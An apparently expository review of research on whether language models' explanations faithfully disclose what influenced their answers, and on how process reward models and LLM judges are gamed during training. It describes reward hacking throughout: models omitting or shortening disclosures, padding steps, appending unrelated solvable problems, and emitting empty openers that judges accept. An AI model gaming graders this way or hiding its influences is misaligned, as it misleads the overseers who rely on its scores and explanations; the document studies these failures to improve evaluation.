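Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained a small language model, T5-base, to answer questions and explain its answers. They trained another copy to propose insertions that would change those answers. In one example, the model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the model's verdict from neutral to contradiction. Its explanation, that a man is not a tall person, did not mention the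 colour.

The researchers tried several insertions per question, including random adjectives and adverbs. A question counted as a failure if any insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The highest failure rates on the three datasets were 37%, 52% and 59%, though a longer search could find more failures. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question.

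The test counts only insertions that change the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can therefore pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Such an explanation mentions every word, so a reader can't tell which ones influenced the answer.

Some versions of the test also give high scores when few answers change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each picture and uses the share of all pictures without a failure as the score. If 4 answers in 100 change and the model never mentions the missing object, the score is still 96%. The paper therefore also reports how often models mention the object when the answer changes.

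### Correlating mentions with influence

The 2024 paper's solution, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), includes insertions that have little effect on the model's answer. For each insertion, the test measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved and whether the explanation mentions the inserted text. The score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores well only if it mentions influential insertions more often than others.

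They measure the movement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. On a question with two options, changing one option's probability from 49% to 51% gives a distance of 0.02, and changing it from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. The 2023 test counts only the smaller change as influential, because only that change alters the most probable answer.

The two tests can disagree about which explanations are most faithful. These are the results for Llama-2-70B when it explained its answers afterwards:

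| Dataset | Influential insertions not mentioned (%) | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (commonsense multiple choice) | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 70.0 | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the 2023 test and the worst on CCT. Its explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most insertions whether or not these had any effect.

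CCT requires answer probabilities, which are not always available for closed models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed Phi-CCT, which keeps the correlation but records influence only as yes or no. This brings back the problem with small changes around 50%. The loss seems modest in practice, since Phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in CCT across models, datasets and prompts, compared with only 9% for the 2023 score.

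The 2025 paper also proves that a model whose mentions are statistically independent of influence cannot score above zero on CCT or Phi-CCT, though the same model could get a perfect score on the 2023 test. Fixed strategies such as repeating everything or saying nothing therefore cannot score above zero, but a model could still do so without any knowledge of its own decisions. For example, a word that clashes with the rest of a sentence is more likely to change the answer, and any sensible explanation is also more likely to mention it. Pairing one model's explanations with another model's changes of answer would be one way to check for this. If the correlation stayed high, the explanations would mostly reflect what sways models in general.

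Other influences are harder to guess. Qwen2.5-72B was 99.8% certain that one description left open whether a man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it became 93.8% certain that he was outdoors, and its explanation did not mention "greyish".

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues more broadly that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. This objection is fair, because a mention test does not involve examining the model's internals. It can show that a hint affected the answer but not how the model used it. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the hint had an effect.

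### When silence earns more than disclosure

A correlation describes a whole dataset, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) therefore reward agreement between what influenced the answer and what the model mentions. The reward is 1 if the model mentions an insertion that influenced its answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. This resembles Phi-CCT for a single example, but the two can rank models differently.

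Take 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer:

| Strategy | Influential insertions mentioned (of 100) | Others mentioned (of 900) | Average agreement reward | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention the insertion | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Repeat the whole question | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mention many insertions | 60 | 90 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Mention few insertions | 30 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

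In the third row, the model earns the reward for 60 influential insertions that it mentions and 810 others that it leaves out, which gives 0.87. The correlation is

(60 × 810 − 90 × 40) / √(150 × 850 × 100 × 900) = 0.42

The formula gives 0/0 for the first two strategies because the model always does the same thing, so the correlation is set to 0 by convention. A model that never mentions its influences earns a higher reward than one that discloses 60% of them, although the first model's explanations contain no information about what influenced it.

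The cause is that few insertions are influential. If p is the share that are, a model that mentions some insertions scores higher than one that mentions none only when p times its mention rate for influential insertions exceeds (1 − p) times its mention rate for the others. With mention rates of 60% and 10%, p has to be above one in seven. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. At that share, a model that mentioned 60% of the influential insertions would have to mention fewer than 0.9% of the others to score higher than one that mentioned none.

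Balancing the data removes the incentive to never mention the insertions. If half the insertions are influential, a model that never mentions them scores 0.50, while one that mentions 60% of the influential insertions and 10% of the others scores 0.75.

Phi-CCT also depends on the share of insertions that are influential. With the same two mention rates, it is 0.52 when half the insertions are influential, 0.42 when a tenth are, and 0.19 when 1.4% are. This share can also change which strategy scores higher. In the table, the model that mentions few insertions scores slightly higher than the one that mentions many, but when half the insertions are influential, it scores 0.40 against 0.52. Influential insertions were rare in the 2025 experiments, and Qwen2.5-72B accordingly seemed more faithful when the prompt asked for concise explanations.

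To avoid this, the 2025 paper proposes F-AUROC. Researchers ask the model for explanations of several lengths and plot the mention rate for influential insertions against the rate for other insertions. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. A model that could follow either of the selective strategies in the table on request would score 0.76, regardless of what share of the insertions were influential.

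### Disclosure rates for hints

Hints that suggest an answer are closer to auditors' concerns than a stray adverb is, because they resemble a leaked answer key or a user who wants agreement. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tests reasoning models with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Such tests are usually scored by the disclosure rate, which is the share of hint-changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Rates vary widely even among small open models, as Jia and colleagues found when they compared two.

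A disclosure rate has the same loophole as the 2023 test because it leaves out cases where the hint made no difference. A model trained to raise the rate could claim to have used every hint it sees. An auditor would then get a false alarm whenever the model had ignored a hint, but these false alarms would not lower the score.

The rate also doesn't measure how often hints change answers. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Hints change 400 of the first model's answers, and it discloses their influence in 240 of those. Hints change 50 of the second model's answers, and it discloses their influence in 10. The first model has a higher disclosure rate (60% compared with 20%) but leaves more influenced answers undisclosed (160 compared with 40). Training could also raise a model's rate without making it disclose any hint more often, if the model stopped following the hints it tends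 not to disclose.

### Training on influence and mention

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the agreement reward. The insertions were either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and the opinions always suggested a wrong answer. The models answered first and explained afterwards, and training rewarded only the explanations. For each model, the researchers built datasets in which half the insertions had changed its answer, so always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it would earn 0.5 on average.

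The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training on the same kind of insertion. The test questions came from the two datasets used in training, and the held-out questions came from two others, ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Insertion and model | Test, before | Test, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
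| Opinions, Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often on balanced data, a Phi-CCT of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree 83% of the time, compared with 52% at 0.038. The evidence of generalisation is much weaker than the paper's headline figure of 0.691 suggests, because the other three held-out scores are between 0.070 and 0.246.

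Models transferred little of what they learned from one kind of insertion to the other. In Cheah and colleagues' results table, Llama scored only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, and 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. Their text instead gives 0.178 as the score on opinions, and they take this as a sign that Llama learned a general link between influence and disclosure. Qwen's score on random words stayed at about 0.21 after training on opinions.

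Learning to recognise an influence also didn't reliably lead models to report it. The researchers used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Qwen's predictions for random words reached a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, but models trained this way still often wrote generic explanations that left the influence out.

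#### Shortened and copied explanations

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. One was shortening the explanation, since a brief one is less likely to mention an irrelevant insertion by accident. Explanations did get shorter, especially when the trained model did not mention the insertion. They describe shortening as a risk-averse strategy and note that shorter explanations may omit context that human overseers need.

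The other was copying large parts of the question so that the inserted word appears. They measured the share of each explanation's words that came from the question, and found no significant increase where the model correctly mentioned an influence. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, which the reward for leaving out irrelevant insertions already discourages. The measure would not detect a model that copied only the few words around the insertion.

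Some of the paper's own examples show that a mention can count without explaining much. Qwen first judged that a description of a cyclist riding down the road did not imply that he was fixing his bike. When the prompt added that a colleague favoured "Maybe, this is neutral", Qwen switched to that option. After training, it gave an ordinary justification based on missing information and then added that the colleague's answer was correct. The explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word "colleague", even though it never said that the colleague's opinion had influenced the answer. A reader might think Qwen had reached the same answer independently.

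A model could also earn much of the reward for opinions by mentioning the opinion whenever it matches the model's own answer, which the model can see when it writes the explanation. This rule requires no knowledge of how the model decided. It would often be right because the suggested answer is always wrong, so a competent model that gives that answer has probably followed the suggestion. No such rule exists for random words, which may be why the scores there are lower. The rule would still help an auditor in many cases, but it would wrongly report an influence whenever the model would have given that answer anyway.

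#### Ceasing to be influenced

A model could also make what it mentions match what influences it by changing its answers. If it ignored every insertion and never mentioned any, the two would always agree and the average reward would be 1. This might be welcome when the insertion is a colleague's wrong opinion, although it would make the model harder to influence without making its reasoning more open about what does influence it. It would be a fault when the insertion is relevant to the answer. Cheah and colleagues give the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" changes Jordan's likely motive, so a model that ignored the word would interpret the story less accurately.

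Their training method removes the direct incentive to do this. They used the original model to determine which insertions were influential, and kept those labels throughout training. A model that learned to ignore an insertion labelled as influential would still get no reward for not mentioning it. But the labels go out of date as the model changes, so the model could be rewarded for disclosing an influence that no longer exists.

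Training could still have changed the answers as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both answers and explanations. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of the gain in Phi-CCT, but they did not measure how much the answers or the model's accuracy changed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's current answers or the original model's. Without knowing how often insertions change the answers before and after training, readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from better disclosure and how much from changed decisions.

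Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful explanation as one of many goals that require a model's outputs to be consistent with each other. They warn that a model can meet such goals by being unhelpful. For example, it might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest also rewarding helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point.

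### Predicting the model from its reasoning

A trace can contain the right word without giving a reader any useful information. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore reward reasoning that helps a second language model, called the simulator, predict what the first model would do on another question.

Suppose the egg problem includes the teacher's opinion and the model answers 40. The simulator is given this question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and must predict what the model would answer if the opinion were removed. If the reasoning shows that the model deferred to the teacher, the simulator can predict a different answer. If the reasoning presents 40 as the result of a calculation, the simulator will probably predict 40 again and be wrong. Hase and Potts use only questions with two options, so if the answer changes,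 it must change to the other option.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers each question with and without the inserted hint, or cue.
2. The simulator tries to predict the answer without the cue from the reasoning written with it.
3. If it fails, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
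4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable. Examples get different weights depending on whether the reasoning helps or misleads the simulator, compared with a simulator that sees only the answer.

Rewriting helps because reinforcement learning can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces. Hase and Potts describe a typical case in which 80% of the initial traces are faithful and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, so the model has a good example to learn from for 98% of the questions. They found rewriting five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

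The reported gains reach 35 points on questions with cues, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. These are described as accuracy points in the abstract, but the paper's main measure for cues is the G-mean. This is the square root of the product of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. Rates of 60% and 90% give √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. A simulator that never detects an influence scores 0, even when influential cues are rare and its plain accuracy would be high.

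Training worked better than describing the test in the prompt or asking the model to reason for longer. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they improved more with it. In the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, however, larger models scored higher on every mention test. That study used everyday commonsense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are often the ones a person would find plausible. Its trend may therefore not extend to influences that a model has some incentive to hide.

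Simulation can also reward things other than faithfulness. When there are two options, one sentence admitting the cue's influence is enough for the simulator to work out the other answer, so the rest of the trace could still be a rationalisation. The rewriting step encourages this because it calls for such a statement. A model that ignored every cue would also be easy to predict. But Hase and Potts do not try to stop models from relying on cues, and their training examples include answers influenced by cues, which should discourage the model from ignoring them.

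The trained models did well on some cues they had not seen, but they did not improve on cues that argue against an option instead of for one. When there are only two options, a professor who rejects A is in effect recommending B, so a model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have handled both kinds of cue. The failure suggests that part of what the models learned was to acknowledge a familiar type of cue.

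Hase and Potts also tested more varied changes, such as reversing a question from "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. They chose cases where the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator needed the reasoning to predict the model's answers. A stock admission about a cue doesn't help with these predictions, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

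## Learned graders of reasoning steps

Mention tests and simulators measure faithfulness, so a model can pass them even when its steps are wrong. A learned grader is a model that reads the steps in place of an expert and checks whether they are valid. It can grade solutions to problems that have no answer key and identify the step where a solution goes wrong. But graders make mistakes, and training on their scores can teach a model to write text that they wrongly rate highly.

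### Labels for single steps

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step, usually from 0 to 1. To train one, developers collect step-by-step solutions and label each step. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for correctness from labels for value.

A correctness label records whether a reasoning step is itself right. People can provide these labels, but the work is slow. PRM800K, the most widely used set, has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems.

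A value label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. A program has a model finish the solution several times and calculates the share of endings that match the answer key, so nobody has to read the step. Suppose a solution to the egg problem begins with the false line "3 × 12 = 38", and a model finishes it eight times. If it corrects the error in six attempts and answers 32, the false line gets a label of 0.75. A correct first step in an olympiad problem gets 0 if all eight attempts fail later. Value labels also share a weakness with final-answer accuracy, because both count a lucky guess as a success.

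Training usually lowers the cross-entropy between labels and scores. For a label y of 1 or 0 and a score r, the loss is

−[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)]

The loss is 0.11 when a grader gives a correct step a score of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives the step 0.1. Some graders output only the score. Others, called generative graders, first write out a check of the step, which takes more computation.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced labels without people or an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. A 14-billion-parameter grader trained on these labels scored 67.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a grader has to find the first wrong step. When the checking model had seen the correct answer, the grader trained on its labels scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues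 explain that a checker that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that end correctly. The difference is only about a point, so the more important result is that the labels were just as useful without the answer key.

### From step scores to one reward

Reinforcement learning often needs a single reward for the whole solution, so developers have to combine the step scores, for which they can use the last score, the mean, the sum or the minimum. The last score is a natural choice for a grader trained on value labels, since it estimates the chance of success given the complete solution. The minimum suits a grader trained to find the first error, since one bad step invalidates a proof.

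Suppose a grader gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, with the third score low because that step contains a mistake. Repairing the mistake raises the last two scores to 0.9. The grader gives every trivial or empty sentence 0.95. The table shows how the reward changes if the model repairs the mistake or does something else.

| What the model writes | Last | Mean | Sum | Minimum |
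|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four steps | 0.70 | 0.675 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| The four steps with the mistake repaired | 0.90 | 0.875 | 3.50 | 0.80 |
| The original plus six trivial steps before the last | 0.70 | 0.84 | 8.40 | 0.30 |
| The original plus a confident closing line | 0.95 | 0.73 | 3.65 | 0.30 |
| One empty opening sentence and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the last score, adding a confident closing line raises the reward more than repairing the mistake does. With the sum, padding raises the reward far more than any other change. Padding also raises the mean, though more slowly, and it takes eleven trivial steps to exceed the gain from the repair. The minimum is the only rule under which neither padding nor a closing line helps. But the minimum, the last score and the mean all give the empty sentence a higher reward than the repaired solution. Only the sum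 gives it a low reward, and the sum also encourages padding the most.

A better grader would reduce some of these problems, for instance by giving the closing line a low score when the solution above it is wrong. It would not fix the problem with empty sentences when a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, because a sentence that claims nothing has no error to find.

### Rewording and broken logic

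*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined two families of open PRMs before and during optimisation. Skywork's graders estimate the probability of success, so the researchers used the last score as the reward. Qwen's grader identifies the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score.

They first used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench and check that each alteration had the intended effect, and recorded how the reward changed. The researchers inspected cases where the reward moved by more than 0.5. A good grader's reward should stay the same for the first four changes in the table and move a lot for most of the others. The figures are average changes in reward for the two 7-billion-parameter graders.

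| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pairing the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
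| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely affected either grader's scores, which is a good result because earlier reward models often gave longer answers higher scores. Broken logic affected their scores unevenly. Qwen's grader usually detected changed numbers but often failed to detect that a solution belonged to a different question.

It is unclear which grader handles mismatched questions better. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises them, with most rewards falling by about 0.8, and that Qwen largely fails to. But in their own averages, shown above, Qwen's reward falls further than Skywork's.

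A small average drop in reward does not always mean the grader is wrong. Some ProcessBench solutions are flawed, so their reward may start near zero and have little room to fall. In the paper's example of an unsupported assumption, the solution includes a claim that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then continues as before. If the final answer is unaffected, there is little reason for a grader that estimates the chance of success to lower its score.

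The small changes in score when the question is missing are harder to defend. A grader can check arithmetic without the question, but a consistent solution can still solve the wrong problem, and the grader can't detect that without the question. The result fits *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), which Tiwari and colleagues cite as evidence that PRMs often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of the causal structure of the reasoning.

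The researchers also searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search was much more successful against the smallest grader than against the other two.

### Training on step scores alone

In the main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from AIME 2024. The step grader supplied the whole reward, and nothing checked the final answers.

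When trained with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter grader, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and its average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Its accuracy on AIME peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems set each year.

With Qwen's grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is an example of the last row of the earlier table. The sentence arguably contained no error, so the grader gave it a perfect score, and with no other steps to lower the minimum step score, the reward was perfect too.

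#### How much of the gain was style

The reward from Skywork's grader might have risen because the solutions were improving without yet reaching the right answer. To test this, the researchers had the trained model solve problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its solutions while keeping the mathematics the same. If the higher reward came from better mathematics, it should have remained high after the rewording.

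| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style and the other 57% to content.

The second label is generous, because the model still got almost every training problem wrong. Whatever survived the rewording therefore did little for its answers, and could include habits that rewording doesn't change, such as doing more algebra than the problem needs.

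The 43% is also approximate. The researchers did not report rewording the untrained model's solutions, so the effect of rewording alone is unknown here. If it lowered the reward by 0.02, as in the earlier test of the larger Skywork grader, style would account for about 38% of the gain. In that earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the reward, whereas rewording solutions from a model trained against a grader of the same family lowered it by 0.169. A team that tested the effect of rewording only before training would have concluded that the grader was insensitive to style.

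#### Why these conditions favour reward hacking

The experiment was close to a worst case for learned graders, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems and nearly all of its attempts were wrong. When correctness barely varies between attempts, most of the variation in reward is grader error, so GRPO mostly reinforces that error. A stronger model or easier problems would have produced some correct solutions for the graders to score higher.

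The researchers trained against only two graders, and the Skywork one was already weak. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, it scored 36.4 on ProcessBench overall and 19.3 on the part drawn from olympiad problems. A reward for correct final answers would also have given the empty sentence no credit. The results are strong evidence that PRMs can fail badly as the only reward, but they do not show how often this happens when developers combine better graders with an answer check.

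### Extra problems, extra steps and single steps

Rahman and colleagues used stronger models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, used their own generative graders to provide the reward, and compared several reward formulas. They found three kinds of reward hacking, each resulting from the formula used.

The simplest reward formula ignored the individual step scores. The grader checked each step and then judged the final answer, and the reward was 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 if not. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The grader judged the appended problem instead and accepted the answer. Checking steps gave no protection because the steps of the appended problem were correct. With two graders that checked steps, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy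 fell almost to zero. With a grader that judged only the final answer, this did not happen until about update 400.

The fix was a format rule under which a solution received no reward unless it had exactly one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

Another formula added credit for the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × v

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the grader marks as correct, and v is the verdict. Suppose a wrong solution has 19 steps, of which the grader accepts 15. Its reward is 0.4 × 15/19 = 0.32. If the model adds 20 trivial correct steps, the reward rises to 0.4 × 35/39 = 0.36, although the solution is still wrong.

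That incentive can have a large effect even though it is small next to the 0.6 for a favourable verdict. When every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict, only the share of correct steps differs, and GRPO scales those small differences up to full-sized advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In one example from the paper, the model solved a problem in 19 steps after 80 updates but took 39 steps on the same problem after 270, splitting simple additions into several lines. This formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

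Step inflation also occurred, when there was no penalty for extra steps, with a formula meant to assign credit more fairly. The formula reinforced a step in a successful solution only if the grader marked it as correct, and discouraged a step in a failed solution only if the grader marked it as wrong. As solutions grew longer, the grader found fewer of the wrong steps. A failed solution receives no penalty if the grader finds no wrong step, so a model can avoid the penalty by writing so many steps that the grader misses the wrong ones. Despite this, a version of the formula produced the team's highest accuracy.

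The remaining formula had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1/n if correct and −1/n if wrong, and credited each token with the total from its own step to the end of the solution. In a correct four-step solution, tokens in the first step receive 4 × 0.25 = 1 before normalisation, and tokens in the last step receive 0.25. If the whole solution is one step, every token receives 1, so the model collapsed its solutions into single steps. This also made mistakes harder to catch, because the grader still tried to divide the text into parts and typically marked the first part as correct.

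These patterns are easier to fix than a preference for a certain style, because anyone can see them by counting steps or reading a few outputs. But each fix addresses only one known pattern, and Rahman and colleagues found the patterns by tracking accuracy on problems with answer keys.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use general language models as judges, without training them on step labels. They commonly give the judge the question, a reference answer and a model's response, and ask it whether the response matches the reference. This is easier than grading steps because the judge can compare the response with a correct answer.

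Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run with such a judge that went wrong. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was supposed to check whether each response matched a reference answer, but it consistently accepted these responses even though they contained no answer. Tiwari and colleagues' model had settled on a sentence almost identical to the second opener with a different kind of grader, where acceptance was easier to understand because the sentence contained no error.

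The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses, alongside the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of judging built with human annotation. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

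| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) | Empty responses accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely predicts this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Ordinary test sets contain real attempts at an answer, so they don't measure how a judge treats a response that is just a colon. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates may not apply to newer models.

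In the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few empty responses while still judging real ones well, but acceptance of empty responses rose again at 32 and 72 billion. One possible explanation is that a large judge solves the question itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without properly reading it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to 0%, which fits this explanation. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation. For many of these items, a judge also needs to see the question to assess the response.

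Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

#### Hardened judges

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 judgements and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. The judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%.

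Most of this robustness came from the original judgements. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the 160,000 examples alone, accepted only 1.1% on average. The new examples mainly improved its worst case, which had been 11.5%. The researchers kept the ten test responses out of the training data, but the test covers only openers and punctuation. They did not test phrases that tend to come later in a solution, such as claims to have checked the result, leaving them to future work, although a model could discover such phrases by itself during training.

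Evidence on judging longer tasks is thinner. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that read an agent's record of a customer-service task and decide whether the agent succeeded. A judge with generic instructions passed 17.3% of the failed attempts, typically ones with a fluent account of success. Instructions refined on labelled examples lowered this to 11.5%, but the difference is only three attempts and may be due to chance.

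Judges can grade reasoning traces incorrectly, and rewarding a model for traces that a judge approves can also teach the model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it.

### When step grading helps

The best-established use of PRMs is choosing among finished solutions. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions to each competition problem. A PRM's top choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader that judged only whole solutions. In an earlier experiment on school mathematics, the two kinds of grader led to similar rates of wrong answers, 14.1% and 14.8%, but the PRM reduced errors in the steps from 4.4% to 3.5%. The earlier experiment matters more for validity because it measured errors in the steps themselves.

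Selecting the best sample also applies limited optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of only about 6.5 nats even for the best of 1,860 samples. The survey finds the case for PRMs much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

#### Crediting the worst step

Some methods change how step scores become rewards during training. The survey describes PURE as prioritising the worst step's reward and suppressing the others. Another method rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these differences are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, so extra steps do not increase the total, as with rewards for information gain.

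The model collapsed under the minimum in Tiwari and colleagues' run with Qwen's grader, but that does not necessarily refute the minimum as PURE uses it. PURE adds a small reward for verified answers, which a model cannot get by writing an empty sentence. The minimum removes the incentive to pad but leaves an incentive to say nothing, which the answer check removes.

#### Grading steps only when the answer is right

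Another option is to count the step grader's score only when the answer is correct. Posterior-GRPO does this for programming, rewarding the reasoning only if the program passes its tests. PAPO uses the step grader only to compare correct solutions with one another.

Suppose four attempts at a problem have step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the second and third reach the right answer. If the step score is the whole reward, the first attempt earns the most despite its wrong answer. If correct answers earn 1 plus their step score and wrong ones earn nothing, the rewards are 0, 1.9, 1.5 and 0. The grader can still make mistakes, but they can no longer place a wrong answer above a right one. The combined reward also distinguishes between attempts when all of them are correct, whereas a reward for correctness alone would give GRPO no training signal.

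According to the survey, training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse in PAPO's experiments, and multiplying the step and outcome rewards brought only small and inconsistent gains. Both methods need an answer key or tests, so they can't be used to train on problems that have neither. A model could still pad its correct solutions if the grader scores padded ones higher.

#### A grader that outperformed the answer key

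Rahman and colleagues report the best result for step checking in this group. With the format rule in place, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of reward and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5 |
| Match with the answer key | 43.9 |
| Verdict of a grader that marks each step | 44.1 |
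| Verdict of a grader that explains each mark in writing | 47.4 |

The fourth reward led to higher accuracy than the answer key on every benchmark. Accuracy was also higher when averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at about 45% compared with 41%. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from training alone.

A fallible grader could beat an answer key by not rewarding right answers reached through wrong steps, which is the main argument for grading steps. But the grader had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so its verdicts may simply have passed on knowledge that the smaller model it graded lacked. Only the version that explained its marks was clearly better than the key, and it is uncertain how much the explanations helped. On three of the benchmarks, the explaining grader was 7 points ahead of the one that only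 marked steps according to the paper's text, but the results table implies a lead of about 3.

The reward in these runs was the grader's final verdict, so its step marks affected training only through that verdict. All six benchmarks score final answers, so the gain is good evidence that the model became better at solving problems, but it is unclear whether its written steps became more valid.

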